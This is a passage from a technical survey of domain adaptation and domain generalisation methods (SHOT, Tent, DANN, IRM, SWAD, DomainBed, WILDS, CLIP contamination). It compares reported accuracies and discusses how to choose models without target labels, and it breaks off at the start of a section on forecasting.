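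SHOT also computes pseudo-labels from clusters in the target data. It averages the target features for each class, weighting each image by its predicted probability for that class, and assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. It then recomputes the averages from these labels, relabels the images, and trains Φ on the new labels.

The method assumes that most target images start near the right class and that the classes are about equally common. If nine of ten target images are 3s and one is an 8, perfect, confident predictions give an IM of 0.33. Confidently labelling five images as 3s and five as 8s gives a higher IM of 0.69, even though at least four of the labels are wrong.

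*Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) reports average accuracy over twelve transfers between clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches as 54.7% for the source model and 68.1% for SHOT. Six methods from 2021 to 2024 in the same comparison averaged between 64.7% and 68.6%, so progress since SHOT seems small for methods of this kind. Because SHOT needs only a model and unlabelled images, someone could run it on a restricted model to try to undo the restriction.

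Tent, a test-time method by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, minimises the entropy of predictions on each batch of target inputs as it arrives. It normalises features with the batch's means and variances and trains only the scale and offset applied afterwards. Training so few parameters risks less damage to the network than retraining all of it.

Minimising entropy makes the model more confident in the class it already favours. A prediction of 60% for one class and 40% for the other has an entropy of 0.67. Moving it to 90% and 10% lowers the entropy to 0.33, whether or not the favoured class is correct. Tent therefore relies on the favoured class usually being correct. It also relies on each batch representing the domain, so a long run of 7s would be a problem because the batch statistics would describe only 7s. Minimising entropy alone also doesn't stop the model from predicting the same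 class for every input, because entropy is lowest whenever every prediction is certain.

### Are the gains real?

Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 conference papers from 2015 to 2021 and reran the algorithms from 20 papers under common conditions. The 19 transfer tasks were MNIST to MNIST-M, six tasks from Office31 (31 kinds of office object in three sets of photographs) and twelve from OfficeHome (65 kinds of object in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs). For each algorithm and task, they ran a 100-step random search over the settings, then trained four more models with the best settings. The table gives the average target accuracy in per cent for some of the methods when the settings were chosen using target labels.

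| Method | MNIST to MNIST-M | Office31 | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.7 | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| CORAL | 69.6 | 83.2 | 63.2 |
| MMD (as in DAN) | 72.4 | 85.1 | 65.0 |
| DANN | 93.8 | 86.7 | 65.7 |
| Entropy minimisation | 56.4 | 85.8 | 66.7 |
| Information maximisation | 60.7 | 86.3 | 67.1 |
| MCC | 63.1 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

(MCC, or minimum class confusion, penalises predictions that divide their probability between classes.)

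DANN closed most of the gap on the digits but gained only three points on OfficeHome. The methods that sharpen predictions gained little or nothing on the digits but had the best results on OfficeHome. This may be because the digit domains differ in one consistent way, coloured clutter, which a domain classifier can detect and training can then remove from the features. Some methods lowered accuracy even when target labels were used to choose their settings. STAR, which trains randomly varying classifiers to disagree on target images, scored 95.0% on the digits but 56.2% on OfficeHome, lower than without adaptation.

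When Musgrave and colleagues reran the methods, they also found smaller gains than those in the literature. In papers from 2021, the best methods scored 32.5 points above an unadapted model and 20.3 above DANN on the OfficeHome task with the largest gap. In the rerun, the differences were 12.7 and 7.9 points. Musgrave and colleagues used smaller training sets and tested on unseen target images, which lowers absolute accuracy, but they also tuned the baselines as carefully as the newer methods. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen (2021), in *Adaptiope*, found systematic problems with the design of the popular datasets, as well as ambiguous labels and poor annotation.

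Sagawa and colleagues found that most of the methods did no better than ERM on eight datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real shifts such as new hospitals, countries and wildlife cameras. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to the datasets and chose settings using labelled data from domains that were neither source nor target. They gave ERM the same tuning and data augmentation as the other methods.

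The clearest successes were on two image datasets. On Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection in tissue slides from a new hospital, ERM reached 82.0%. Noisy Student reached 86.7%, and SwAV, which first trains the network on unlabelled images by grouping similar ones, reached 91.4%. CORAL (77.9%), FixMatch (71.0%), DANN (68.4%) and plain pseudo-labelling (67.7%) all scored below ERM. ERM's accuracy varied by about seven points between runs, so the smaller differences are unreliable. Augmentation alone had raised ERM from 70.8% to 82.0%, a larger gain than any adaptation method then added.

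When models predicted wealth from satellite images of new countries, the correlation between predicted and true wealth fell from 0.49 under ERM to 0.36 under CORAL and 0.33 under DANN. The methods also failed to help on text and molecules. Faulty implementations probably don't explain these results, because all the methods except CORAL beat ERM on a standard transfer from photographs to sketches. Better methods might still gain a lot from the same images. On FMoW, a land-use dataset, ERM scored 58.7% when trained with true labels for the "unlabelled" images, while the best adaptation method scored 37.8%.

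### When a better starting model does more

Using a stronger pretrained network can help as much as adaptation. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) retrained adaptation methods in a common framework with several network architectures. On transfer from photographs to clip art, the best method's relative improvement over the unadapted model was 20% with ResNet-50, the usual network in this field, but only 7% with the newer Swin. Without adaptation, Swin scored 55.5%, slightly above the best published result for ResNet-50 with adaptation, 54.5%.

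Kalluri and colleagues also found that using a quarter of the unlabelled target data usually gave accuracy within a percentage point of that achieved with all of it. This seems consistent with the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, although Kalluri and colleagues present it as a conflict. In the theory, the amount of unlabelled data affects only how precisely one can estimate the distance between domains. Once that estimate is good, the bound doesn't imply that more data will help.

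Negative transfer means that transfer makes the result worse. *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (Xu, Nakada and colleagues, 2025) defines it relative to training from scratch on the target data. Unsupervised adaptation has no target labels to train on, so its natural baseline is the unadapted source model.

By this standard, Kalluri and colleagues found consistent negative transfer on GeoPlaces, where a model learns to recognise types of place from American photographs and is then tested on Asian ones. A network pretrained on ImageNet scored 34.6% without adaptation and between 26.9% and 33.0% with four adaptation methods. All four also scored below the unadapted model when the network was pretrained on pictures of places or of plants and animals instead. Pretraining on places raised the unadapted score to 42.0%, higher than any adapted model's. Kalluri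 and colleagues used each method's default settings, so better tuning might have avoided some of the losses.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to freeze the source features, add a second feature extractor trained on the target, and fit a small classifier to both sets of features. In their theory, the error is then guaranteed to shrink at least as fast with more data as it would in training from scratch, up to logarithmic factors. But the method needs labelled target data, which unsupervised adaptation does not have.

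*Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026), a small study of sentiment classifiers built on frozen language models, also suggests that adaptation is not always worth doing. Adaptation was unnecessary for SST-2, a target close to the training data. For sentences from financial news, matching distributions recovered much of the accuracy that general-purpose models had lost, while a model pretrained on financial text did best with a different objective that used only labels. The study covers two targets, and according to its conclusion, the results need testing on more targets and with repeated runs.

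### Choosing settings without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings to choose, including the weight w, the learning rate and when to stop training. Researchers normally choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on held-out labelled data, but here the target has no labels. Source accuracy is an imperfect substitute. Musgrave and colleagues found that models with low source accuracy also did badly on the target, but high source accuracy did not ensure high target accuracy.

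In practice, many researchers have used target labels to choose their models. Of the 49 papers that Musgrave and colleagues examined, 35 had public code, and the code for 30 of those selected models by their accuracy on all the target labels. Six papers claimed to use a recognised label-free procedure, but the code for five of them used target labels. The practice persists in source-free adaptation. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that, on one benchmark, the results reported for all the methods it compares with were their best accuracy according to target labels.

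Several scores can stand in for target accuracy:

- Deep embedded validation (DEV) measures the loss on held-out source examples and gives more weight to those that resemble the target. It can produce extreme values when the weights barely vary.
- Circular validation adapts from source to target, labels the target with the result, adapts back again and checks the answers against the true source labels. It doubles the training.
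- Information maximisation can serve as a score as well as a training objective.
- Soft neighbourhood density (SND) gives high scores to models whose target features each lie close to many others.

Musgrave and colleagues tested all of these scores except circular validation. They used each score to choose the algorithm, its settings and the stopping point. On MNIST to MNIST-M, the model chosen using information maximisation had 54.1% accuracy, while the best available had 95.2%. On all 11 tasks, the model chosen using SND did no better than guessing, because a network that maps all images to one cluster gets an excellent density score. The models chosen using DEV were also at the level of guessing until Musgrave and colleagues excluded those that had lost more than 2% of their source accuracy. With this filter, DEV led to 67.0% accuracy on the digits.

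The label-free scores do even worse when compared with no adaptation. On three of the four OfficeHome tasks in this test, the filtered choices of both DEV and information maximisation were less accurate than the unadapted model in the main experiment. The figures come from different splits of the target data, so gaps of a point or so mean little, but several gaps are larger. On the transfer from product pictures to art, the models selected using the two scores had accuracies of 53.5% and 50.2%, against 59.5% without adaptation.

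A score for choosing models can look reliable with a particular algorithm because there is little to lose by choosing badly. With BSP, which limits the dominant directions in the features, choosing by information maximisation instead of target labels lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. But BSP scored 62.1% on OfficeHome, slightly below no adaptation.

Lalou and colleagues compared label-free scores for choosing settings across images, text, tables and brain signals. Circular validation had a correlation of 0.71 with target accuracy, but DEV, SND and prediction entropy had almost no correlation with it. Even a circular validation score close to 1 could go with an accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. When they chose settings by label-free scores, the alignment methods brought little or no gain on OfficeHome, where the unadapted network scored 58%, DAN 56%, and DeepCORAL and DANN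 59% each. On brain signals, DANN scored 41%, against 54% without adaptation. These results may still be slightly optimistic, because they picked the score for each method by the average accuracy it gave on the real target datasets.

The domain classifier's accuracy can also be a misleading guide to choosing settings. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a study of predicting people's aesthetic ratings of images, chose the training schedule for DANN so that this accuracy stayed around 0.5. That confirms that the two domains' features are hard to tell apart, but they would be equally hard to tell apart if the method had matched a class in one domain with a different class in the other.

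The best recent result comes from combining scores. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained a range of adaptation algorithms on seven transfers between sets of brain scans or chest X-rays, and saved 150 versions of each. With each of 13 label-free scores, they picked one version of every algorithm. They averaged the predictions of all these picks to give each target image a provisional label, then chose the single model that agreed with these labels most often.

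The models chosen by agreement averaged 84.5% accuracy. Choosing by the best single score gave 81.5%, and choosing by target labels would have given 90.8%. Taking the version with the lowest source error gave 80.7%, so most of the more elaborate scores added little or nothing. Agreement is informative only if the models make different mistakes. If every algorithm misclassifies the same kind of scan, the rule will favour a model that does so too. The comparison also includes no unadapted model, so it doesn't show whether adapting was worthwhile.

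An alternative is to label a few target images. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) describes model selection as unresolved and cites earlier work that labelled 300 target samples by hand for this purpose. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 300 images would be within about 4.5 points of that figure 95% of the time. This is precise enough to detect a collapsed model or serious negative transfer, but usually not to rank two good methods. Musgrave and colleagues object that any labelled target data would be better used for training, since the task is then no longer unsupervised. For someone who has to deploy a model, however, a small test set may be more useful than a slightly better model of unknown accuracy.

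### What adaptation offers for robustness

When adaptation works, it raises accuracy on the target domain that supplied the unlabelled data. The loss has no term for any other target domain. A network adapted from MNIST to MNIST-M has learned to ignore coloured patches, but it has not been trained on images containing the neighbouring digits that often appear beside a house number in SVHN. In the 2010 bound, SVHN has its own distance from the source and its own best combined error, and reducing the distance to MNIST-M need not reduce either.

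The wildlife-camera dataset in WILDS has unlabelled images from 3,215 additional cameras but none from the target cameras, and none of the adaptation methods improved on ERM there. Adaptation can also reduce accuracy on the source. On Camelyon17, DANN lowered accuracy at the original hospitals from 90.6% to 86.9%.

Adaptation can therefore improve robustness to the shift towards one specified target domain, but if the hospital replaces its scanner, the model may need to be adapted again with new images.

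## Domain generalisation to domains never seen

In domain generalisation, the trainer has no target data, so no method can measure how far the source data is from the target data or bring their features closer together. Most methods assume that some property stays the same in every domain, and use the differences between the source domains to find it. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores which domain each example came from.

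### A useful feature that reverses

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) designed Coloured MNIST, a dataset on which ERM fails. They gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A classifier that recognises every digit therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of images in the test domain.

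In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label 85% of the time and the digit 75% of the time. When the two disagree, colour is more likely to be right, so the best classifier for the pooled data follows colour on every image. This gives 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test domain. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, measured 10.0% for ERM.

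They also tested on each of the other two domains, training on the remaining pair. ERM then scored 71.7% and 72.9%, close to the ceiling of 75%. In both cases the training data include the reversed domain, so colour matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled images and the network learns the digits instead. The average over the three tests, 51.5%, combines these two scores with one complete failure.

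### Objectives that use the domain labels

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every training domain. Colour fails this requirement, because a classifier should trust it more in one domain than in the other. Checking the requirement exactly would mean fitting a separate classifier for each domain at every training step, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation. They multiply the model's outputs by a number w and minimise

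Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²],

where Rₑ is the loss in domain e and λ is a weight that the trainer chooses. If making the outputs larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some domain, the derivative there is not zero and the model pays a penalty.

Two simpler methods also use the loss on each training domain. V-REx, by Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, adds a multiple of the variance of these losses to the training objective. GroupDRO minimises the loss on whichever domain is currently worst.

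A small calculation on Coloured MNIST shows how the methods differ. The labels are coded as −1 and 1, and the loss is squared error. One rule outputs ±0.7 according to colour, and the other outputs ±0.5 according to the digit. These magnitudes minimise each rule's error on the pooled data.

| Rule | Loss where colour matches 90% | Loss where colour matches 80% | Sum | IRM penalty (λ = 1) | Variance |
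|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.02 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Digit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |

ERM selects the colour rule because its summed loss is lower. IRM selects the digit rule only if λ is above about 12, and V-REx only if the weight on the variance is above about 25. GroupDRO selects the colour rule at any setting, because that rule's worst loss is 0.65 and the digit rule's is 0.75.

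Arjovsky and colleagues proved a general version of this last point. Under mild conditions, minimising the worst loss across the training domains is equivalent to ERM with some weighting of those domains. With any weighting of the two training domains of Coloured MNIST, colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of the data and remains the better predictor.

GroupDRO suits a different problem, in which the training data already contain the difficult cases but too few of them to affect the average loss. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out that a large network can fit its training data perfectly, which leaves almost no loss on any group and so no worst group for GroupDRO to improve. With stronger regularisation or early stopping, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two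 image tasks.

V-REx's variance term penalises the correct rule if one domain has noisier labels than another, because the rule then has unequal losses across the domains.

The guarantee for IRM, which covers only linear models, is that a rule invariant across enough sufficiently different training domains is invariant across all domains. For inputs with d dimensions and a representation of rank r (the number of independent directions it keeps), the guarantee requires more than d − r + d/r training domains. With ten dimensions, that is more than 7 domains at rank 5 and more than 19 at rank 1. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, but they found that two domains were often sufficient in practice.

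Critics have questioned how far IRM's success on Coloured MNIST extends. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of the two features, so that colour had the stable relation to the label, which made the failures of IRM's practical version easier to see. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) built variants of the dataset in which the link between colour and label has different causes. In one variant, p(y|x) is the same in every domain, so a model that learns this relation correctly should use colour, and IRM's penalty has no error to correct.

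The results are also sensitive to the settings. Arjovsky and colleagues used a penalty weight of about 91,257 on Coloured MNIST, a value that according to *Fishr* (2021) came from a random search over 50 trials.

### Augmentation and averaged weights

Data augmentation, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe as "feature removal", makes a model ignore a feature by varying it at random during training. Converting Coloured MNIST to greyscale, for instance, would solve the problem, but the trainer must already know that colour is the unreliable feature. For photographs, the usual random crops, flips and colour changes are guesses about what will differ in a new domain.

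Augmentation that helps on familiar domains can fail to help on new ones. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) compared several techniques on the PACS images. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised accuracy on held-out training-domain images from 96.6% to 97.6%, but lowered it on the unseen domain from 85.3% to 83.8%.

SWAD itself changes neither the data nor the loss. It looks for a flat minimum, a set of weights around which small changes barely raise the loss. The reasoning is that a new domain shifts the loss surface, and weights in the middle of a wide valley are more likely to have a low loss after the shift than weights at its edge. An earlier technique, stochastic weight averaging, finds such points by averaging snapshots of the network. In the notation of *SelfReg* (2021), with a snapshot ω every c steps from step m onwards, the averaged weights are

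ω_swa = (1/(k+1)) Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ ω_{m+ic}.

SWAD takes a snapshot of the model's weights at every training step. It starts when the loss on held-out source data stops falling and ends when that loss has stayed about 20–30% above that level for several checks.

On five image benchmarks, SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy on unseen domains, against a published figure of 63.3% for ERM. The like-for-like gain is probably smaller, because Cha and colleagues trained three times as long on the largest dataset, and ERM reached 64.2% when they reran it under their own conditions. SWAD still beats that rerun by 2.7 points, and it needs no penalty and no separate choice of stopping point.

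Whether flatness explains the gain is less clear. SAM, which searches for flat minima directly, did not significantly improve on ERM on PACS. Cha and colleagues reply that they measured flatter minima for SWAD than for SAM. But SWAD also averages thousands of snapshots, which smooths out the random variation of a single run and could also explain the gain. Their theory bounds the target loss by the worst loss near the chosen weights plus a distance between domains. It assumes that every domain labels inputs in the same way, so it gives no guarantee against a feature like the colour in Coloured MNIST.

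### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, each tested on different datasets with different networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them under the same conditions. It has seven datasets:

- Coloured MNIST
- Rotated MNIST, with digits turned by 0 to 75 degrees
- PACS and OfficeHome, each with images in four styles
- VLCS, with photographs from four older collections
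- Terra Incognita, with wild animals photographed by cameras at four locations
- DomainNet, with almost 600,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" held out one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the held-out one. For each algorithm and held-out domain, it tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. It repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, data splits and initial weights, training 45,900 networks in total.

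They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. The first uses held-out examples from the pooled source domains. The second, leave-one-domain-out validation, trains on all but one of the source domains, tests on the one left out, repeats this for each source domain and averages the results. The third uses labels from the target domain, which domain generalisation does not allow, but it shows what a method could achieve with an ideal choice of setting. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for seven of the nine algorithms.

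| Method | All datasets, source validation | All datasets, leave one domain out | All datasets, target labels | Coloured MNIST, source validation | Coloured MNIST, target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 | 51.9 | 58.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
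| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 58.3 |

(CORAL, MMD and DANN are the alignment methods from domain adaptation, applied here to the source domains.)

No algorithm beat ERM's average by as much as one point under any of the three rules. The largest lead was MMD's 0.9 points with leave-one-domain-out validation. That lead came entirely from Coloured MNIST, where both methods did worse than guessing (42.6% for MMD and 34.2% for ERM).

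ERM also beat the best published result on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, for instance with 67.5% against 65.5% on OfficeHome. They attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and say the older methods might improve with the same treatment. DomainBed therefore showed that much of these methods' apparent advantage came from weak baselines, not that the methods are useless.

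Cha and colleagues reproduce later figures from the same benchmark, covering 13 specialised methods on the five datasets without digits. Four methods scored above ERM's 63.3%, led by CORAL with 64.5%. V-REx scored 61.9%, IRM 61.6% and GroupDRO 60.7%. Most of each shortfall comes from DomainNet, where all three scored about 34% and ERM scored 40.9%. On the other four datasets, V-REx and ERM scored almost the same.

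### Choosing a model without target data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. For example, when λ = 0, IRM is the same as ERM and relies on colour, but with a suitable large λ it can learn the digits. The name "IRM" therefore covers a range of models, some of which fail completely on Coloured MNIST. Choosing λ requires an assumption about the target domain, as does the training method.

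Source validation relies on the target resembling the pooled sources. When the reversed domain of Coloured MNIST is the target, a model that classifies by colour scores about 85% on the validation data, while one that classifies by digit shape scores at most 75%. Source validation therefore rules out the settings that would have worked on the target. This explains why IRM scores 51.8% in the table when settings are chosen by source validation and 70.2% when they are chosen using target labels.

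Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that all domains are random draws from the same distribution over domains. This method did even worse on Coloured MNIST, probably because each trial model trains on a single domain, which gives no evidence that colour is unreliable.

Li, Wu and colleagues changed the validation data instead. They first trained a network to predict which source domain an image and its label came from, so it learned features whose relation to the label varies between domains, such as colour. They paired each validation image with one that had similar values of those features but the opposite label, so that colour no longer predicted the label in the balanced set. Choosing models on this set, with no change to training, raised accuracy in the reversed domain from 10.2% to 40.1% for IRM and from 10.2% to 49.9% for V-REx. When they balanced the training batches as well,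 plain ERM reached 69.7%.

Researchers disagree about which rule is best for less extreme shifts. In DomainBed, source validation gave higher averages than leave-one-domain-out validation. Li, Gouk and Hospedales object that accuracy on familiar domains overestimates accuracy on new ones and favours models that are too complex. In their experiments with simple classifiers on fixed features, holding out whole domains led to stronger regularisation and better results.

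In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested a combination of the two rules more strictly. He designed the combined rule on VLCS and OfficeHome, where he had measured the target accuracy of all 64 candidate settings for each task. The rule keeps the 16 best settings by source validation, then picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out score, which is the mean accuracy across the held-out domains minus the standard deviation. He then applied the rule unchanged to two new datasets, Terra Incognita and SVIRO, which shows the interiors of ten car models.

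Compared with plain source validation, the new rule gained 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. It did better on 5 of the 14 target domains and worse on 9. All 14 settings it chose had better leave-one-domain-out scores than the settings they replaced, but performance on the target domains did not improve correspondingly.

The rule may have had little room to improve on source validation, which already chose settings within 0.9 points of the best candidate on average on the two datasets used to design the rule. Repeated training runs with the same settings also varied by more than a point, enough to hide a small improvement. The study covers only short training runs of one small network, and every candidate was a version of ordinary training. The result therefore suggests that source validation is adequate for tuning ERM on images whose style or location changes,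 but doesn't help with choosing λ when a feature reverses.

### Gains in multimodal benchmarks

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers ERM and eight specialised methods on six datasets and 95 transfer tasks. They trained 7,402 networks and chose settings using validation data from the source domains. They also trained a model directly on each target domain to estimate the achievable performance.

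The table shows average accuracy in per cent on unseen domains when training on several sources.

| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the target | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens (actions filmed in three kitchens), video and audio | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 | 45% |
| HAC (actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures), video and audio | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 | 8% |
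| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 | 28% |
| Sentiment in videos, with text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 | 10% |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements over ERM "marginal". That is fair for sentiment and perhaps for HAC, but not for EPIC-Kitchens or motor faults. On EPIC-Kitchens, the best method closed almost half of the gap to a model trained on the target. On motor faults, the gain was 8.3 points, which would matter to motor operators, and Dong and colleagues themselves describe the best methods there as "significantly outperforming ERM".

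The best of the eight methods can only be identified from the target results. MBCD came first on EPIC-Kitchens but last on motor faults, below ERM. Even so, a single method chosen in advance could have improved on ERM. MOOSA had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten multi-source comparisons (four combinations of inputs on each of the two action datasets, plus motor faults and sentiment), by between 1.0 and 8.3 points. CMRF and JAT also beat ERM in all ten, mostly by less than MOOSA did.

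It's less clear whether these are gains in generalisation. MOOSA trains on additional tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another, which may simply help the model use video and sound better in any domain. The gains are also small compared with the effect of poor inputs. Blurring the video on HAC lowered the methods' scores by 8 to 13 points, several times the best method's lead over ERM on clean data.

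### Is ordinary training enough?

In recent results on DomainBed, ERM still compares well with other methods that use the same network. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, reran 12 existing methods on four of its datasets with ResNet-50. ERM averaged 68.7%, and only two of the 12 did better, the best reaching 69.4%. CORAL, which led the original comparison, averaged 66.9%. Chen and Seghouane's new method reached 69.5%. A variant of it improved from 69.2% to 77.2% when they replaced ResNet-50 with a newer architecture and trained for twice as many steps. For someone who needs a better classifier, the choice of network seems to matter far more than the choice of method.

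Results are similar for the naturally occurring shifts in WILDS. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, point out that ERM outperformed CORAL on unseen domains in seven of nine problems. CORAL still had the smaller performance gap between familiar and unseen domains in seven of the nine.

Sener and Koltun attribute this to excess training risk. The error on a new domain is the error on familiar domains plus the gap between the two. In an invented example, ERM has an error of 10% on familiar domains and a gap of 15 points. A penalty reduces the gap to 10 points, as intended, but raises the familiar error to 18%, so the error on the new domain rises from 25% to 28%. The poor results of V-REx, IRM and GroupDRO on DomainNet may have a similar cause, since even ERM gained three points there from longer training.

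Their remedy is to reduce the penalty only as far as this does not interfere with minimising the training loss. At each step, the update may differ from the ordinary gradient only by a limited amount, and this limit shrinks during training. They report improvements on WILDS for CORAL and two other methods, including V-REx. But they acknowledge that the remedy is unsuitable when the source data contain a strong misleading feature. In Coloured MNIST, ignoring colour lowers the best possible training accuracy from 85% to 75%, so any successful method must have a higher training loss.

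A second defence of specialised methods is that the benchmarks have too few training domains. Most DomainBed datasets provide three, which is too few for the theoretical guarantees to be informative and may also be too few to separate stable features from unstable ones. MMDG-Bench gives some indirect support. When Dong and colleagues trained on one motor condition instead of three, every method had an accuracy between 2% and 18% on the hardest transfer. They suggest that much of the improvement in multi-source training comes from the wider range of sources rather than the algorithms. But more domains would help ERM too, so the specialised methods wouldn't necessarily overtake it.

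The benchmarks may also test the wrong kind of shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, and note that in practice one could label a few cartoons instead. Li, Wu and colleagues distinguish changes of style, as in PACS, from changes in how a misleading feature relates to the label, as in Coloured MNIST. When moved to an unseen domain, ERM lost 11 points on PACS and 35 on Coloured MNIST.

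They also found the second kind of failure in real photographs. They selected pictures of celebrities so that wearing a hat predicted whether they had a beard, then reversed the link in the test domain. ERM recognised beards correctly in 16.8% of the test pictures, and none of 13 specialised methods exceeded 23.5% when tuned by source validation. Their balancing method reached 61.0%, but it scored slightly below ERM on PACS and OfficeHome.

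ERM is therefore a sensible default when only the style of the images changes, but a poor choice when a misleading feature is likely to reverse. The source data may not show which case applies. In Coloured MNIST, the two training domains are as compatible with a new domain where colour matches the label 85% of the time as with one where the correlation reverses. In the first case, the colour rule would beat the digit rule by ten points. Learning the digits is better only if the trainer expects colour to match the label in fewer than 75% of the new images.

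## What counts as unseen for models pretrained on web data

An experiment shows that a method generalises to a new domain only if the test domain was absent from training. DomainBed keeps the test domain out of fine-tuning, the final stage of training, but the network has already been pretrained on a much larger set of images. Older networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. Many newer methods start from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Sketches, paintings and cartoons are common on the web, so CLIP's training data probably included every style in PACS.

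CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give each image and its caption similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers. To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This "zero-shot" classification needs no labelled examples of the classes. Researchers who study the effect of the training data train open versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images.

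### Removing near-copies, then a whole style

CLIP may do well on sketches because its training data contained near-copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), using ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of ImageNet's classes. About 3% of the sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M. CLIP classified up to 69% of duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those without a close match.

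For each test sketch, researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%. They concluded that CLIP learns more general features from the scale and diversity of its data.

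But this procedure removed only images close to particular test images. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs from the training set but left sketches of other animals. Domain contamination means that the training data contain the style of the test domain, even if they contain no copies of the test images. The 2023 experiment did not control for it, because that would have required a reliable way to recognise every sketch in LAION.

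For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous cases. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, with thresholds strict enough for 98% precision on validation images. By this count, renditions make up at least 7.9% of deduplicated LAION, or about 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The 2023 training set from which near-copies of six test sets had been deleted was still at least 6.4% renditions.

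They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training data | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

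Accuracy on renditions was less than half as high without renditions in training. The second row is the cleaner comparison because the random sample also contains many ambiguous images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so a larger set of photographs would probably not have removed it.

Some transfer remained, since 17.8% is well above the less than 1% that guessing among hundreds of classes would give. Part of the 17.8% may come from imperfect filtering, because at 98% precision about a million of the 57 million "natural" images could be something else.

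The two studies are compatible. Much of CLIP's accuracy depends on having trained on other images in a style similar to the test sketches, but it doesn't need near-copies of them.

### Later data from a familiar domain

In forecasting, researchers can rule out copying by testing models on events that happened after the models were released. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared 13 forecasting methods, six of them pretrained, on data from 1 January 2026 onwards. The data fell into seven groups: weather, air quality, electricity, exchange rates, and daily, weekly and monthly Wikipedia page views.

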